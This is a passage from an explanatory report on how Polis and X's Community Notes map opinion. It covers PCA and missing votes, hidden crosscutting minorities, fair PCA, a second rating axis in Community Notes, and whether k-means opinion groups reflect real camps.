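Other methods also model why a vote is missing. *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (2020) estimates how likely each member of the French National Assembly is to vote at all, and how much supporting a text changes that likelihood. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) tested a related approach on 159,186 US Senate votes. The approach scored 2–7% better than the best competing method on three ranking measures. About 70% of the entries in the Senate data were filled, so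 the gain might not carry over to a conversation in which people vote on 15% of the statements.

Polis has one advantage over a parliament here, because its software decides which statements people see. If it stored the probability of showing each statement, analysts could give more weight to votes on statements that were unlikely to appear. Gelauff recommends that platforms record these probabilities, which the current exports omit. The weighting would help with votes missing because of routing, but not with those missing because people quit a conversation that didn't interest them.

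A map could also show how uncertain each position is. *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (2021), a study of the Colombian Senate, simulated parliaments with 10%, 40% and 60% of votes missing. Each legislator's range of plausible positions widened as more votes went missing, and the effect seemed larger for those at the political extremes. Small and colleagues partly showed this uncertainty by drawing people with fewer votes more faintly on their map of the Uber consultation, although k-means still assigned each of them to one of the two groups.

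## Which disagreements survive on a map with one or two axes?

Even if every participant votes on every statement, a map with one or two axes leaves out some disagreements. PCA keeps the disagreements with the most variance, and we can calculate which those are when opinions follow a simple pattern.

### What PCA keeps

Suppose a share p of participants agrees with a statement and everyone else disagrees. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the average is 2p − 1 and the variance is 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p). The variance is 1 when opinion is evenly divided, 0.64 when 20% agree and 0.19 when 5% agree.

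Now suppose an issue has m statements and the same people agree with all of them. An axis that gives these statements equal weight has the variance of all m columns together. If views on this issue are unrelated to views on every other issue, PCA gives it an axis of its own, with

variance = 4mp(1 − p)

A two-axis map shows the two issues for which this number is highest. In the example population, they are the first and the second.

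| Issue | Statements (m) | Share who agree (p) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 50% | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 20% | 1.28 |
| All | 11 | | 10.28 |

The map keeps 9 of the 10.28 units of variance, or 87.5%. That is excellent by the usual standard, since the map from the Uber consultation kept 28.2%. But the 100 people occupy only four points on it, each holding 5 members of the minority and 20 people who disagree with them on the third issue. No later step that uses only positions can separate the 5 from the 20, because their coordinates are identical. With a single axis, the map would keep 58% of the variance and also lose the second issue, which divides the population in half.

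The percentage of variance is an average over everyone, so it doesn't show whose views are lost. In the example, any position on the map implies the average answer of −0.6 to both statements on the third issue. The map is therefore off by 0.4 on each statement for people in the majority, who answered −1, and by 1.6 for people in the minority, who answered +1. The squared error is 0.32 for each person in the majority and 5.12, sixteen times as large, for each person in the minority. The 20 people in the minority are a fifth of the population but account for 80% of the error. Grossi asks whether minimising the total squared error, as PCA does, can be justified from a democratic standpoint. The example gives a reason to doubt that it can, because the total can be small even when a few people are badly represented.

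The crosscutting minority vanishes completely because its view is unrelated to anything else on the map, not just because it is small. In the other version of the example, the minority has the same size and the same two statements, but all 20 members come from the 25 people who agree on both of the larger issues. Their view now correlates with views on the other issues, so both axes tilt slightly towards it. The 20 land about 1.2 units from the other 5 people in their row, compared with 3.5 units between the two sides of the second issue on the original map.

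### Why the number of statements matters

The formula includes both the number of statements and the number of people. An issue needs a variance above 3 to replace the second issue on the map, and the number of statements required to reach that variance depends on the size of the minority.

| Size of the minority | Variance per statement | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 9 |
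| 5% | 0.19 | 16 |

If someone adds three more statements on the third issue and the same 20 people agree with them, the minority appears on the map. The second issue disappears from it, although it still divides people 50 to 50 and nobody has changed their mind.

The extra statements can add variance without adding information. If one statement proposes opening the library on Sundays and another proposes keeping it closed, the two columns are mirror images, and together they have twice the variance of one. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in voting-advice applications, which are websites that match voters with candidates by comparing their answers to a questionnaire. Including the negation of a question in these questionnaires effectively doubles the question's weight.

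They measured the effect of choosing questions, but not how much duplicates change the advice, using data from Smartvote, a Swiss site with 75 questions. Up to a fifth of eligible voters used the site in 2023. Keeping only the questions that favoured a particular party made its candidates appear among the top recommendations up to 261% more often. This is the worst case, with a designer who knows everyone's answers and wants to help one party. Smartvote compares full sets of answers and doesn't use a map. But its distances, like the variance in PCA, add up squared differences over all the questions, so an issue with more questions counts for more.

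On Polis, participants write most of the statements, and an issue that attracts twenty statements may well matter more to people than one that attracts two. That is a reasonable defence of letting the number of statements shape the map, but the number also depends on who likes writing and what the convener admits. Moderators in the Uber consultation removed repetitive statements, which saves participants time but also reduces the variance of whatever people repeated most. Small minorities have the most difficulty getting their issue onto the map. In a conversation with 332 participants, the median in Gelauff's data, a 5% minority has about 17 members. They would need to get 16 statements admitted, nearly one each, for their issue to have more variance than an evenly divided issue with three.

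### How many dimensions political opinion has

If most disagreements lined up with one another, a map with two axes would lose little. The longest-running evidence comes from roll calls, the recorded votes of legislators. Political scientists analyse these votes with scaling models, which place each legislator on one or more axes and predict votes from those positions. One or two axes explain most votes in the US Senate, and in recent decades the second axis has added almost nothing. Many researchers conclude that senators disagree along a single line from left to right.

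Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, showed that one axis can seem to be enough even when legislators disagree about many separate issues. They simulated legislatures of 101 members in two parties, gave the members independent preferences on 1 to 20 issues, and applied a standard scaling model to 525 votes from each legislature. When the parties did not differ, the results looked like the real Senate's only with about three issues or fewer. When the parties stood far apart on a few issues, one axis seemed to be enough whether there were 1, 7 or 15 issues in total. Moderate polarisation was enough to produce this effect, at about the level of the 1959–61 Senate, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War.

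They had replicated several of these findings with PCA, and the variance formula helps explain them. Suppose a legislature votes on ten unrelated issues, with three evenly divided votes on each. Each issue carries 10% of the variance. If the votes on four of the issues then split along party lines, those four merge into one axis with 40% of the variance, while the other six keep 10% each. An analyst sees one large axis followed by several small ones that look like noise. A two-axis map would omit five of these seven lines of disagreement.

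Analysing each party separately removes the difference between the parties, and in the simulations this roughly recovered the true number of issues. In the real Senate, the chamber as a whole looked increasingly one-dimensional from 1945 to 2010, but Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks found very little sign of this trend within either party. The within-party analysis necessarily leaves out votes on which that party was united.

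The same approach would work on the example population. The 50 people on one side of the first issue don't vary on it, so a new map of those 50 would show the second and third issues. Ten members of the minority would appear on that map, and the other ten on the map of the opposite side. An analyst would still have to notice that the two sets of ten hold the same view, but would not have to know about the minority beforehand.

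Other work on Congress also finds more than one dimension, though not fifteen. According to *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, votes within most major bills and policy areas have several dimensions, even though whole Congresses look one-dimensional. Lee (2026), in *Collective contributions to polarized voting*, modelled Senate votes since 1971 and found that three dimensions fit well, one of them a shared tendency towards consensus. A fourth improved the fit slightly, mostly in earlier sessions. Lee attributes most of the rise in polarised voting to a fall in the number of votes with bipartisan support. As on Polis, the pattern depends on which questions people vote on as well as on their views.

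Ordinary people's opinions are less orderly than politicians'. *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) tested scaling models by hiding 10% of the answers, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. This guards against adding axes that only fit chance patterns.

| Data | Correct without any axis | Correct with one axis |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate votes, 2005–07 | about 70% | nearly 90% |
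| US public, 28 survey questions, 2012 | about 62% | about 69% |

Adding more axes did not noticeably improve the predictions for either politicians or the public. The method can detect further dimensions where they exist, since similar models find 30 or more in people's film ratings. Marble and Tyler conclude that both politicians and the public have one-dimensional preferences, but that most of the public's views on particular policies are idiosyncratic, meaning the shared axis doesn't explain them.

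This evidence suggests that adding a third or fourth axis to a map of general political opinion would not reveal many large hidden groups. But a survey that spreads 28 questions over many topics can hardly detect a crosscutting minority that agrees on one topic. If a topic has a single question, and views on it are unrelated to everything else, no other answer helps predict them. The model then classifies the minority's view as idiosyncratic, however firmly its members hold it.

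The number of useful axes also differs between countries. Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *SimPol*, analysed a 2016 survey of 23 European countries. In Western Europe, people's position on the left–right scale was related to their other political beliefs in a consistent direction. The pattern was much less consistent in Eastern Europe, so a convener there has less reason to expect one main axis to summarise a conversation.

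### Prediction and readability

The main defence of using a few axes is that they predict most votes. In the example population, if we guess each person's votes from the majority at their point on the map, we get the nine statements on the first two issues right for everyone and the last two statements right for 80 people. That makes 1,060 of 1,100 votes, or 96%, compared with 55% if we ignore the map and guess the overall majority's answer to every statement. But all 40 errors are votes by the minority on its own issue. On those two statements the map is right 80% of the time, the same as guessing without it. A high overall rate shows that the map captures the large issues, but we need the accuracy for each statement to tell whether it captures the small ones.

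Tests that use party membership have the same limit. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* reduced 11,614 people's answers to 29 questions to positions on a two-dimensional map. These positions predicted whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican with 75% accuracy, compared with 76% using the full answers. This is good evidence that the map preserves party differences, which were the subject of the study. But the accuracy would be just as high if the map had lost a minority found equally in both parties.

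The other defence is that people can read a flat map. *Modern Dimension Reduction* (2021), an introduction for social scientists, says that visual patterns in more than three or four dimensions are nearly impossible to interpret. A town council can look at two axes and ask what they mean, which it could not do with a table of 128 columns. This is a reason to draw two axes, but not to form the opinion groups from only those two, since software can calculate with ten axes and still draw two. Polis uses the same two axes for both purposes, so the display's limit also restricts which disagreements can shape the groups.

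### Fair PCA

Grossi proposes, as an open problem, finding a two-dimensional map that loses little information and guarantees some form of fairness. The closest existing method is fair PCA. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues introduced it in *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) to limit the loss for named groups, after finding that ordinary PCA reproduced photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's, even when they sampled men and women equally.

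For each group, the method compares the error on the shared map with the error on the best map for that group alone:

loss(G) = error of G on the shared map − error of G on its own best map

With two groups, fair PCA chooses the shared map that minimizes the larger of their average losses. A group's loss is its error on the shared map minus its error on the best map for that group alone. The method subtracts the second error because some groups are hard to represent accurately on any flat map. Comparing plain errors might make the map worse for one group without improving it for the other. Samadi and colleagues prove that the best solution gives both groups the same average loss.

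In the example population, let the groups be the 20 and the 80, and measure all answers from the average of the whole population. The ordinary map gives each member of the minority an error of 5.12. A map made for the minority alone would show the first and third issues and leave out the second, with an error of 3, so the minority's average loss is 2.12. The majority's own best map is the ordinary one, so its loss is 0. Fair PCA keeps the first axis and turns the second until it mixes the second and third issues and both losses are 1.18. People then have these positions on the second axis:

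| | Minority on the third issue | Majority on the third issue |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the second issue | 2.80 | 0.92 |
| Disagree on the second issue | 0.21 | −1.67 |

With fair PCA, the minority no longer lies on top of people who disagree with it. The map keeps 80% of the variance instead of 87.5%, which seems a small loss, but the axis is harder to read. The people at 0.21 and 0.92 are the closest neighbours on it, yet they disagree on all five statements about the second and third issues. Sharing out the distortion this way may be fairer, but a reader who takes closeness for agreement will now wrongly conclude that these people agree.

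A flat map was enough here, but in general the algorithm may need up to k − 1 extra axes to protect k groups. Ten groups could therefore require up to nine extra axes, too many for a map that people can look at.

Later versions make fair PCA easier to use. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) adds the axes one by one, balancing the groups' losses at each step. The method ran in under three seconds on all its test data, which would be fast enough for a live conversation. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) lets users choose how much overall accuracy to give up for the worst-represented group.

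Their definitions of loss need care when a group is defined by a shared opinion. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) describes a method for finding the axes that explain the most variance for the worst-off of several populations. If we measure variance around each group's own average, as is usual, neither group in the example has any variance on the third issue, because its members all gave the same answers. The method would return the ordinary map, with the minority still hidden. A criterion that works for women and men, who differ among themselves in many ways, can fail for a group defined by its members' agreement.

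All these methods also need a list of who belongs to which group. A convener who collects personal details could list women, tenants or rural residents, but a crosscutting minority of opinion may not match any of these categories. The convener could instead define the group by its votes on one statement, but in a conversation with 128 statements, someone has to choose among 128 possible statements. An analyst who already knows that the same 20 people agree with two statements can report that without these methods.

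KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, try to find the group automatically. They search for the division of people into two groups with the largest difference in average loss, look for the features that distinguish the groups, and then apply fair PCA. No fast exact method is known for this search, so their main algorithm starts from a rough division and moves one person at a time whenever the move increases that difference.

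They tested it on student records, where the poorly represented group differed mainly in features linked to socioeconomic disadvantage. Their settings would need to change for a vote matrix, because each group must have at least five times as many people as there are columns. That would mean 55 people per group in the example population and 640 in a conversation with 128 statements. Even with a lower minimum, one division into two groups cannot describe several separate minorities.

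A simpler check is to list each person's error on the ordinary map. In the example, this finds the minority at once, because 20 people have an error of 5.12 and everyone else has 0.32. In a real conversation, many people would have large errors for unrelated reasons, so an analyst would still have to look for statements that people with large errors agree on.

### Nonlinear maps

Nonlinear methods such as UMAP, like the alternatives to PCA in *Red Dwarf*, don't use straight axes. They are designed to keep people with similar answers close together, which can reveal a small group that PCA would place on top of its neighbours.

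In the example population, such a map could show each set of five minority members with identical answers slightly apart from its 20 neighbours. It would not bring the whole minority together, because minority members have more in common with those neighbours than with most other minority members. A reader would see four small, separate groups and no sign that they share a view.

The choice of questions matters for nonlinear maps too. *Feature Learning for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction toward Maximal Extraction of Hidden Patterns* (2022) notes that maps of US political surveys often show only two clusters, left and right. It reweighted 12 questions from a 2020 survey before applying UMAP, reducing the influence of questions such as political ideology. The resulting map showed other subgroups and no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. The same answers can therefore produce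 quite different maps, and an analyst has to decide which one to show. Readers would find that decision harder to check than with PCA, where they can look up how much each statement contributes to an axis.

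## What does a single axis of disagreement miss in Community Notes?

Community Notes uses bridging, which ranks content by support from people who usually disagree instead of by total support. X identifies those people with a single axis, while a Polis map has two.

### How X decides which notes to publish

X fits a model that predicts the rating each person gives each note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

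predicted rating = overall average + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on the axis, and their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept covers the support that the other terms don't explain. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used the same model to look for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both accept, and they describe this kind of intercept as a measure of agreement that doesn't depend on sides.

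Suppose ten people rate each of two notes. The overall average is 0.3, all rater intercepts are 0, and raters on the left have a factor of +1 while those on the right have −1.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the date of a photograph | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calls a right-wing politician a liar | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

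Eight of the ten raters found each note helpful, so a simple count would tie them. But the model explains the second note's ratings mostly by the axis, predicting 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right. X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, so only the first note appears under its post.

If only the left had rated the second note, the ratings could mean that everyone likes it or that only the left does. Wojcik and colleagues settle such cases by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. To fit eight helpful ratings from the left, the note's intercept and factor must add up to 0.7. The split with the lowest penalty is about 0.12 for the intercept and 0.58 for the factor, so the note stays unpublished until people on the right support it too.

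This first axis is useful. In a survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen with the model to notes chosen by simpler methods, such as requiring 84% of ratings to be helpful. Respondents found the notes chosen with the model more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

### X's reasons for using one factor

The pilot had only 124,241 ratings of 7,088 notes after filtering, so Wojcik and colleagues used one factor to avoid overfitting, or learning chance patterns that don't recur in new ratings. Adding a second factor only reduced the error on ratings the model wasn't fitted to from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and replicate. They expected to add factors as the number of contributors grew.

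According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X still used one factor in 2026. It had added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, but each also places people on a single axis. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed about 1,700 times as many ratings as the pilot data contained, so overfitting is no longer a good reason to rule out a second factor, though interpretability may still be.

### Testing for a second axis

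Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two factors for each rater and note, using the 212.9 million ratings from X's public release of June 2026.

To test whether the extra factor improved predictions, they withheld 2% of the ratings and predicted them with different numbers of factors. They measured the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted and actual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1.

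| Factors | Error on withheld ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second factor improves predictions about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. These figures come from the 55.7 million ratings X released in July, because that smaller release had replaced the June one. Andreou and Sirivianos had tested up to two factors on the June ratings, where the second reduced the prediction error by 0.0152.

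The two axes accounted for 57% and 43% of the variance in the notes' positions. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, the split was 50–50, even though the two factors no longer helped to predict anything. An even split therefore doesn't show that the second axis matters, and a better test is whether that axis helps to predict withheld ratings.

A second axis could still improve predictions merely by recording each note's topic. To test for this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes they had classified as about either COVID and vaccines or Ukraine and Russia. They learned raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings of notes on eight other topics, such as immigration, climate and scams, and kept those positions fixed. They then used half the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

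| Topic left out | Error with no axis | Error with the first axis | Error with both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis reduced the error more than the first did. Shuffling the raters' positions on the second axis eliminated this gain. People therefore seem to bring a second attitude from one topic to another, and it helps predict which COVID notes they will find helpful.

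### Is the second axis trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. The main evidence for the second label is the average position of each topic's notes on that axis. Notes on Ukraine and COVID are furthest from zero, at −0.195 and −0.194. Notes on immigration, the topic that divides raters most on the first axis, average only −0.025 on the second. This fits the idea that arguments about vaccines are partly about whether to believe health agencies, while arguments about immigration are mostly partisan.

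But the evidence for what the second axis measures is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Nobody asked the raters whom they trust. The transfer test doesn't confirm the label either, because its second axis correlated only weakly with the main fit's second axis (0.26), and just as strongly with the main fit's first. Part of the second axis may instead reflect region or language, since the groups to which X assigns raters by region, country or language explain 7.1% of the variance in active raters' positions on it.

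The second axis, whatever it measures, would be hard to find by looking for distinct groups of raters. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the first axis form two peaks, while positions on the second are spread continuously.

### Notes that cross the political divide

Andreou and Sirivianos examined how the second axis relates to publication among the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the first axis. They sorted these notes into five equal groups by distance from the centre of the second axis. The group furthest from the centre had about half as many ratings as the nearest group, which alone could keep many of its notes unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore repeated the comparison for notes with more ratings.

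| Minimum number of ratings | Published, least divided on the second axis | Published, most divided on the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

X rarely publishes notes that divide people on the second axis, even if raters on the left and right judge them much alike. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, the published share is still only 11.7% for those that divide people this way, compared with 71.5% for those that don't.

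This drop can't be attributed to X's single axis alone, because note intercepts also fall when the model has a second one. Before any minimum number of ratings is applied, the average intercept falls from 0.793 in the least divided group to 0.581 in the most divided with one factor, and from 0.801 to 0.563 with two. (These values come from a refit and can't be compared with X's threshold of 0.40.) Adding a second factor would therefore not get these notes published under the current rule.

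Two more invented notes show why. The first cites a health agency that half the people on each political side trust. Those who trust the agency rate the note helpful, and the others rate it not helpful. The second is so vague that everyone rates it somewhat helpful. Both notes average 0.5 on the left and on the right. The overall average is again 0.3, so a one-factor model gives both notes an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0. A two-factor model gives the first note a second factor of 0.5 but leaves its intercept at 0.2.

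With one factor, strong support from half the raters looks the same as lukewarm support from everyone. The second factor preserves that difference, but X still has to decide how to use it. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the current rule, while requiring it across either one would be more permissive. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend a model with more than one axis but leave this choice open. X can't make the choice from the ratings alone, because an accurate note that distrustful people reject and a misleading note that only they support can have equally divided ratings.

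### Notes on the main political divide

Political disagreement keeps even more notes unpublished. In the two-factor analysis, X published only 0.45% of notes that divided raters on the first axis but not on the second. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the first axis in 13 countries, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from before March 2025.

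Researchers estimated the politics of accounts whose posts had received notes from the members of parliament those accounts followed. An account's position on its country's main political divide predicted which side of X's axis the notes on its posts would fall on. If we pick one account at random from each side, the prediction puts them in the right order about 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. X's model therefore finds the main political divide in countries other than the United States, where X developed it.

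That is consistent with the evidence for a second axis, because a one-factor model will find the largest divide whether or not there are others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that in some countries, notably Japan and Brazil, X's axis partly followed attitudes towards elites and institutions. X's single axis may therefore combine two kinds of disagreement, in proportions that differ between countries.

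X published about 12% of the notes that called a post misleading, classified 3% as not helpful, and never reached a decision on the other 85%. In all four elections that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, notes about the election did worse than other notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
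| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The figure was 39% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system's design leads it to publish too few notes on polarising content, because even an accurate note needs agreement across the main divide. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a 2026 case. Fifty notes disputed a false claim that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes, but none reached consensus.

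Some notes are missing for reasons other than bridging. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on a study that found Community Notes failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the US midterms. Contributors may never have written notes on some of those claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that they had written notes for only 12.5% of the posts on which users requested one.

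### Pressure on minority raters

Since September 2022, X has also given each rater a score that rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages raters in the minority to give the rating they expect to match the final status.

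After the change, the share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and their average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Newcomers might account for some of this, so Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who were active before and after. For this group, the correlation between their actual ratings and those implied by their positions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

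These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and no comparison group was exempt from the new score. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) interprets a similar pattern more favourably. It found that raters and notes became less divided after X introduced the bridging algorithm in March 2022, while the notes' helpfulness stayed the same. A rater who moves towards the centre may have become less partisan or may be hiding an opinion, and the model would assign the same position either way.

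Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how well the model predicts their ratings, so that people who consistently disagree with the majority keep their influence. This reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by 5.7%.

But their proposal still uses a model with one axis, which could create a new problem for people whose views follow the second. Someone who consistently rates notes by their own trust in the institutions cited would appear erratic under that model. In the health agency example, the model predicts 0.5 for everyone and is wrong by 0.5 each time. The more a person's ratings follow the second axis, the less weight that person would get. Weighting raters by consistency would therefore work better in a model with both axes.

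### Too few raters

Notes can also remain unpublished because the people whose ratings they need never rate them. Participation is very uneven. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), highly active contributors are also substantially more politically polarised. Because the model minimises error over ratings rather than people, these contributors have more influence on where the axis lies.

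*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) points out that authors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. If the authors who leave tend to write notes that divide people on the second axis, the system will gradually lose those views, though nobody seems to have tested this.

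In small language communities, the shortage of raters matters more than the number of axes. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the share of notes published in ten languages, then recalculated it as if notes in each language had received as many ratings as notes worldwide. For Greek, they calculated the share published among notes with 5 to 9 ratings, 10 to 19 ratings and so on, then averaged these shares, weighting each by the proportion of notes worldwide in that range.

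| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published after adjusting for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

Greek notes are published less often than average, but the gap disappeared once Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings. After that adjustment, only Hindi notes remained below the worldwide rate. Greek notes lie further out on the second axis than other notes, but this had no overall effect on their adjusted published share.

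The adjustment has limits. Publication can attract more ratings, so a note's number of ratings is partly a result of being published. Compared with other notes with similar numbers of ratings, Greek notes appeared less often if they had fewer than 100 ratings and more often if they had 100 or more. The language labels are approximate because the analysis identified languages by their characters.

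Even so, the two problems have different remedies. A second axis would record a disagreement that the current model leaves out, but it would not give a Greek note any more ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest recruiting raters in the smaller languages and using machine translation so that more people can rate each note. They advise against lowering the publication threshold for those languages, since a coordinated group needs fewer members to sway the result when there are few raters.

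## Are the camps that clustering reports really there?

Polis uses k-means, which puts every participant it clusters into a group but doesn't test whether those groups are separate camps. Community Notes places raters on a continuous line, so X never has to divide them into camps.

### What k-means minimises

For a given K, k-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total of

Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

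where xᵢ is person i's position, μ(i) is the average position of that person's group, and the sum runs over everyone. A gap between groups isn't required. Cutting a population in two lowers the total whenever its members don't all stand at the same point, and further cuts can lower it again until every group consists of identical people. K-means therefore finds K groups in almost any data, and analysts need a separate rule for choosing K.

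Suppose residents' opinions fall along a line in a normal distribution, with most people near the middle and fewer towards either end. With K = 2, k-means splits the distribution at its middle. The average of each half is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from the split, so the two "camps" have averages about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Camp membership accounts for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in opinions.

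Statisticians call the best K averages for a distribution its principal points, and *Principal Graphs and Manifolds* (2008) explains that k-means searches for them. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (2018) lists them for the bell curve.

| Groups | Group averages, in standard deviations from the middle | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.80, 0.80 | 64% |
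| 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 81% |
| 4 | −1.51, −0.45, 0.45, 1.51 | 88% |
| 5 | −1.72, −0.76, 0, 0.76, 1.72 | 92% |

When k-means divides this town into two camps, it cuts the curve at its highest point. About 8% of residents stand within a tenth of a standard deviation of that cut, more than in any other strip of the same width. An analyst could still truthfully report two camps that account for 64% of the variation in opinion, or a moderate camp and two wings that together account for 81%. The two camps' averages, −0.80 and 0.80, would be the same in a town with half its residents at each of those positions and nobody in between.

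In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) ran k-means on simulated data with 2,000 people and six variables, using the silhouette coefficient to choose between 2 and 10 clusters. They repeated each clustering from different starting points and measured how well the results matched, with 1 meaning identical groups. They did the same with a real survey of 8,360 university students, using six scales that mostly measured kinds of anxiety.

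| Data | K chosen | Silhouette | Match between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no groups | 10 | about 0.135 | 0.33 |
| Bell-shaped, variables unrelated | 7 | about 0.115 | 0.34 |
| Bell-shaped, variables correlated | 2 | about 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Student survey | 2 | about 0.31 | 0.999 |

The correlated data form one elongated cloud, and k-means cut it across the middle in the same place every time. In the survey, it split students almost equally into those with lower scores on all six scales and those with higher scores. Pinto and colleagues interpret this as a cut through a continuous range of severity, not as two types of student. K-means can find groups that do exist. In simulated data with five well-separated groups, the analysis selected K = 5, with a silhouette of about 0.82.

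Votes on related statements usually correlate too, so a Polis conversation without separate camps could easily end with two opinion groups.

### Why Polis doesn't choose one group

The Computational Democracy Project's *K-means* describes the silhouette coefficient as a measure of how well the clustering explains the data. Polis uses it only to compare clusterings with two to five groups. The coefficient is undefined for a single group, so Polis can never choose K = 1.

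Artificial groups can still have a fairly high silhouette coefficient. Splitting the bell curve in half gives an average of about 0.55. The clearly separate trios at positions 1 to 3 and 9 to 11 scored 0.83, so 0.55 could be mistaken for moderately good evidence of two camps. Many of the 85 conversations in Gelauff's data that ended with two groups may have two real camps, but we can't tell which ones from the number of groups alone.

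### Real groups can still hide a minority

In the example population, the groups on the map are real. The 100 people occupy four separate points, one for each combination of views on the first two issues.

| Groups | Size of each group | Minority members in each group | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50, 50 | 10, 10 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 50, 25, 25 | 10, 5, 5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 |

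The silhouette is highest with four groups, where it reaches its maximum of 1. A perfect score shows only that the groups are compact and far apart on the map. The minority makes up exactly 20% of every group in all three cases. Agreement with the statements on the third issue is equally common in every group, so these statements don't distinguish the groups.

Clustering the full votes instead of the map positions makes little difference when K is small. With K = 2, k-means splits people by their views on the first issue, which has the most variance. With K = 8, it would separate the minority from the majority, but it would also split the minority into four groups of five people. Polis doesn't use a K above five.

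### Can anyone reproduce the reported groups?

Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, using the software's candidate values of K but not the state left by the previous calculation.

| Groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
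| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The two counts agreed in 70 of the 112 conversations. The recomputed count was higher in 33 and lower in 9. So in more than a third of these conversations, the count depended on how the calculation had arrived at the final votes as well as on the votes themselves.

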